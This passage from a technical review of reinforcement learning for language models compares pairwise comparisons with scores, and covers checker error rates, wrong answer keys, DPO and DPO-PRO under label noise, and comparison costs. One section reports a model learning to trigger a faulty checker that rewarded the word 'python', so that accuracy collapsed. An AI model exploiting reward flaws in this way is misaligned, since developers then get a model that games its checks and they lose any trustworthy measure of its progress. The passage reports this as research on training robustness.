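| Scores normalised separately for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 52.3 | 55.1 |

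Comparisons had a clear early advantage, but by the second pass, scores normalised separately for each criterion matched the all-pairs win rates. Adding the criteria together before normalising lets those with the widest range of scores dominate, which may be why the simpler numerical method stopped improving.

Tournaments scored highest, but Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, and the table gives the best one at each stage. After two passes, the ten settings scored from 46.0 to 55.1. The same model judged reports in training and on the benchmark, so some of each gain may reflect that model's preferences instead of better reports.

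### How much checker error can training tolerate?

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Checkers make mistakes too, and may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, or pass a faulty program because no test covers the fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

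Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise both error rates in one number:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

$J$ is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, the analysis predicts that the model improves when $J$ is positive, stalls when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. In experiments with a small programming model, the change in performance reversed direction at zero, as predicted. In theory, with unlimited training and no penalty for departing from the original model, a positive $J$ below 1 affects only the speed of learning.

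Turning a checker's pass/fail marks into win rates would not change the advantages in GRPO. If ties count as half a win, all passing responses share one win rate and all failing responses share a lower one. Normalising these two values gives the same result as normalising 1 and 0.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well training with numerical rewards tolerates errors by randomly inverting test results on short Python problems. When they inverted the results for a whole group of responses together, the average reward on new problems stayed within 1 percentage point of training without added errors at error rates up to 20 per cent. It was about 2 points lower at 30 per cent and much lower from 40 per cent. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, up to 2.9 points at an error rate of 20 per cent.

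Errors on individual responses did more damage than errors on whole groups. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the best reward was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Normalisation probably contributes to this difference. When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero, and inverting the whole group does not change that. If the checker wrongly fails one response, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. With independent errors at a rate of 10 per cent, 57 per cent of all-correct groups contain at least one such mistake.

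Tolerance of noisy rewards also varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of questions reduced one model's final mathematics score only from 75.9 to 72.0. A model of similar size from another family collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent were flipped.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key repeats every time the question comes up. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key has 17. If the model never answers 17, every response gets a reward of 0 and the question is wasted. If the model sometimes answers 17, training makes that answer more common. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls these inactive and active noisy labels, respectively.

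Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the active kind of noise by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. They found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in an existing dataset were correct, which had made training look more tolerant of noise than it was. After they removed those, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. When 50 per cent were wrong, methods that correct for random errors did no better than plain GRPO.

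*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder effect from similar errors, with most results close to those from clean training when up to 30 per cent of answer keys were wrong. The two findings are compatible if the first few wrong keys lower results by only a point or two. Real mistakes may do more harm. Zhu and Kang also corrected 62 per cent of the examples in a sample of database-query problems, and models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

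The most harmful errors are those the model can learn to trigger. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under clean training. Comparisons derived from that checker would also favour responses containing the word.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of maximising a reward $R$ while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi$ for that goal satisfies

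$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

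where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$, the difference in brackets is 0.14. The policy then implies a 53 per cent chance that a judge prefers $y_w$.

In October 2025, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a variant called DPO-PRO. For each pair, it takes an estimate $q$ of the probability that a judge prefers the first response. It then trains against the least favourable probability $p$ that satisfies

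$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

where $\rho$ controls the amount of caution. If $q$ is 0.7, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model already favours the first response, DPO-PRO trains as if the probability were only 0.555. This discourages confidence on uncertain pairs.

To test it, they changed each true probability to what it would be if a fixed share of labels (the noise level) were flipped at random. A reward model supplied the true probabilities and graded the trained models' responses. The table compares the average grades with those of DrDPO, an earlier robust variant.

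| Method | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 781 | 656 | 499 |
| DrDPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |

Every version of DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO at a noise level of 0.3 and better at 0.6. But at 0.6 most labels are flipped, so a response that is truly preferred 90 per cent of the time is preferred in only 42 per cent of the labels.

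The formula may explain why caution helps there. With $\rho = 0.1$, the permitted range of $p$ includes one half whenever $q$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, and it is then safest to treat the two responses as equal. At a noise level of 0.6, every $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so DPO-PRO should treat every pair as a tie and stay close to the reference model. It does better because it ignores misleading preferences, though it doesn't recover the true ones. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO-PRO with the same $\rho$ ignores every pair with a true preference weaker than 87.5 per cent, which probably explains its low grade.

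DPO-PRO also needs more information than R3M or a symmetric loss, which can work with one label per pair. If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the permitted range shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated $q$ by asking a model judge about each pair ten times. Neither experiment included a model trained on equally noisy scores, so they don't show whether scores would have tolerated the noise better.

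### The cost of comparing

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ responses takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgements, while scoring them takes $G$. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, doubles the number of comparisons.

| Responses per prompt | Scores | One knockout tournament | All pairs | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 | 240 |

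The delay is smaller than one would expect from these numbers, because the judgements can run in parallel. With groups of eight, Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds per training step for all-pairs comparisons and 3 seconds for scores. With groups of sixteen, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. A single knockout tournament takes about as much compute as scoring, but Yang and colleagues got their best results by repeating tournaments three to eight times.

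For mathematics and code, the extra judgements add nothing if the comparisons only restate a checker's marks. For instruction-following, comparing can make the feedback worse, because the judge may reward tone over compliance. Comparisons are most promising for long reports and images, though a fair test would allow the scoring judge the same number of judgements. Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 judgements, enough to score each response three or four times and average the results.

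Win rates also make progress harder to monitor. They average one half within any group, however good or bad the responses are, so developers need a separate evaluation to tell whether the model is improving.
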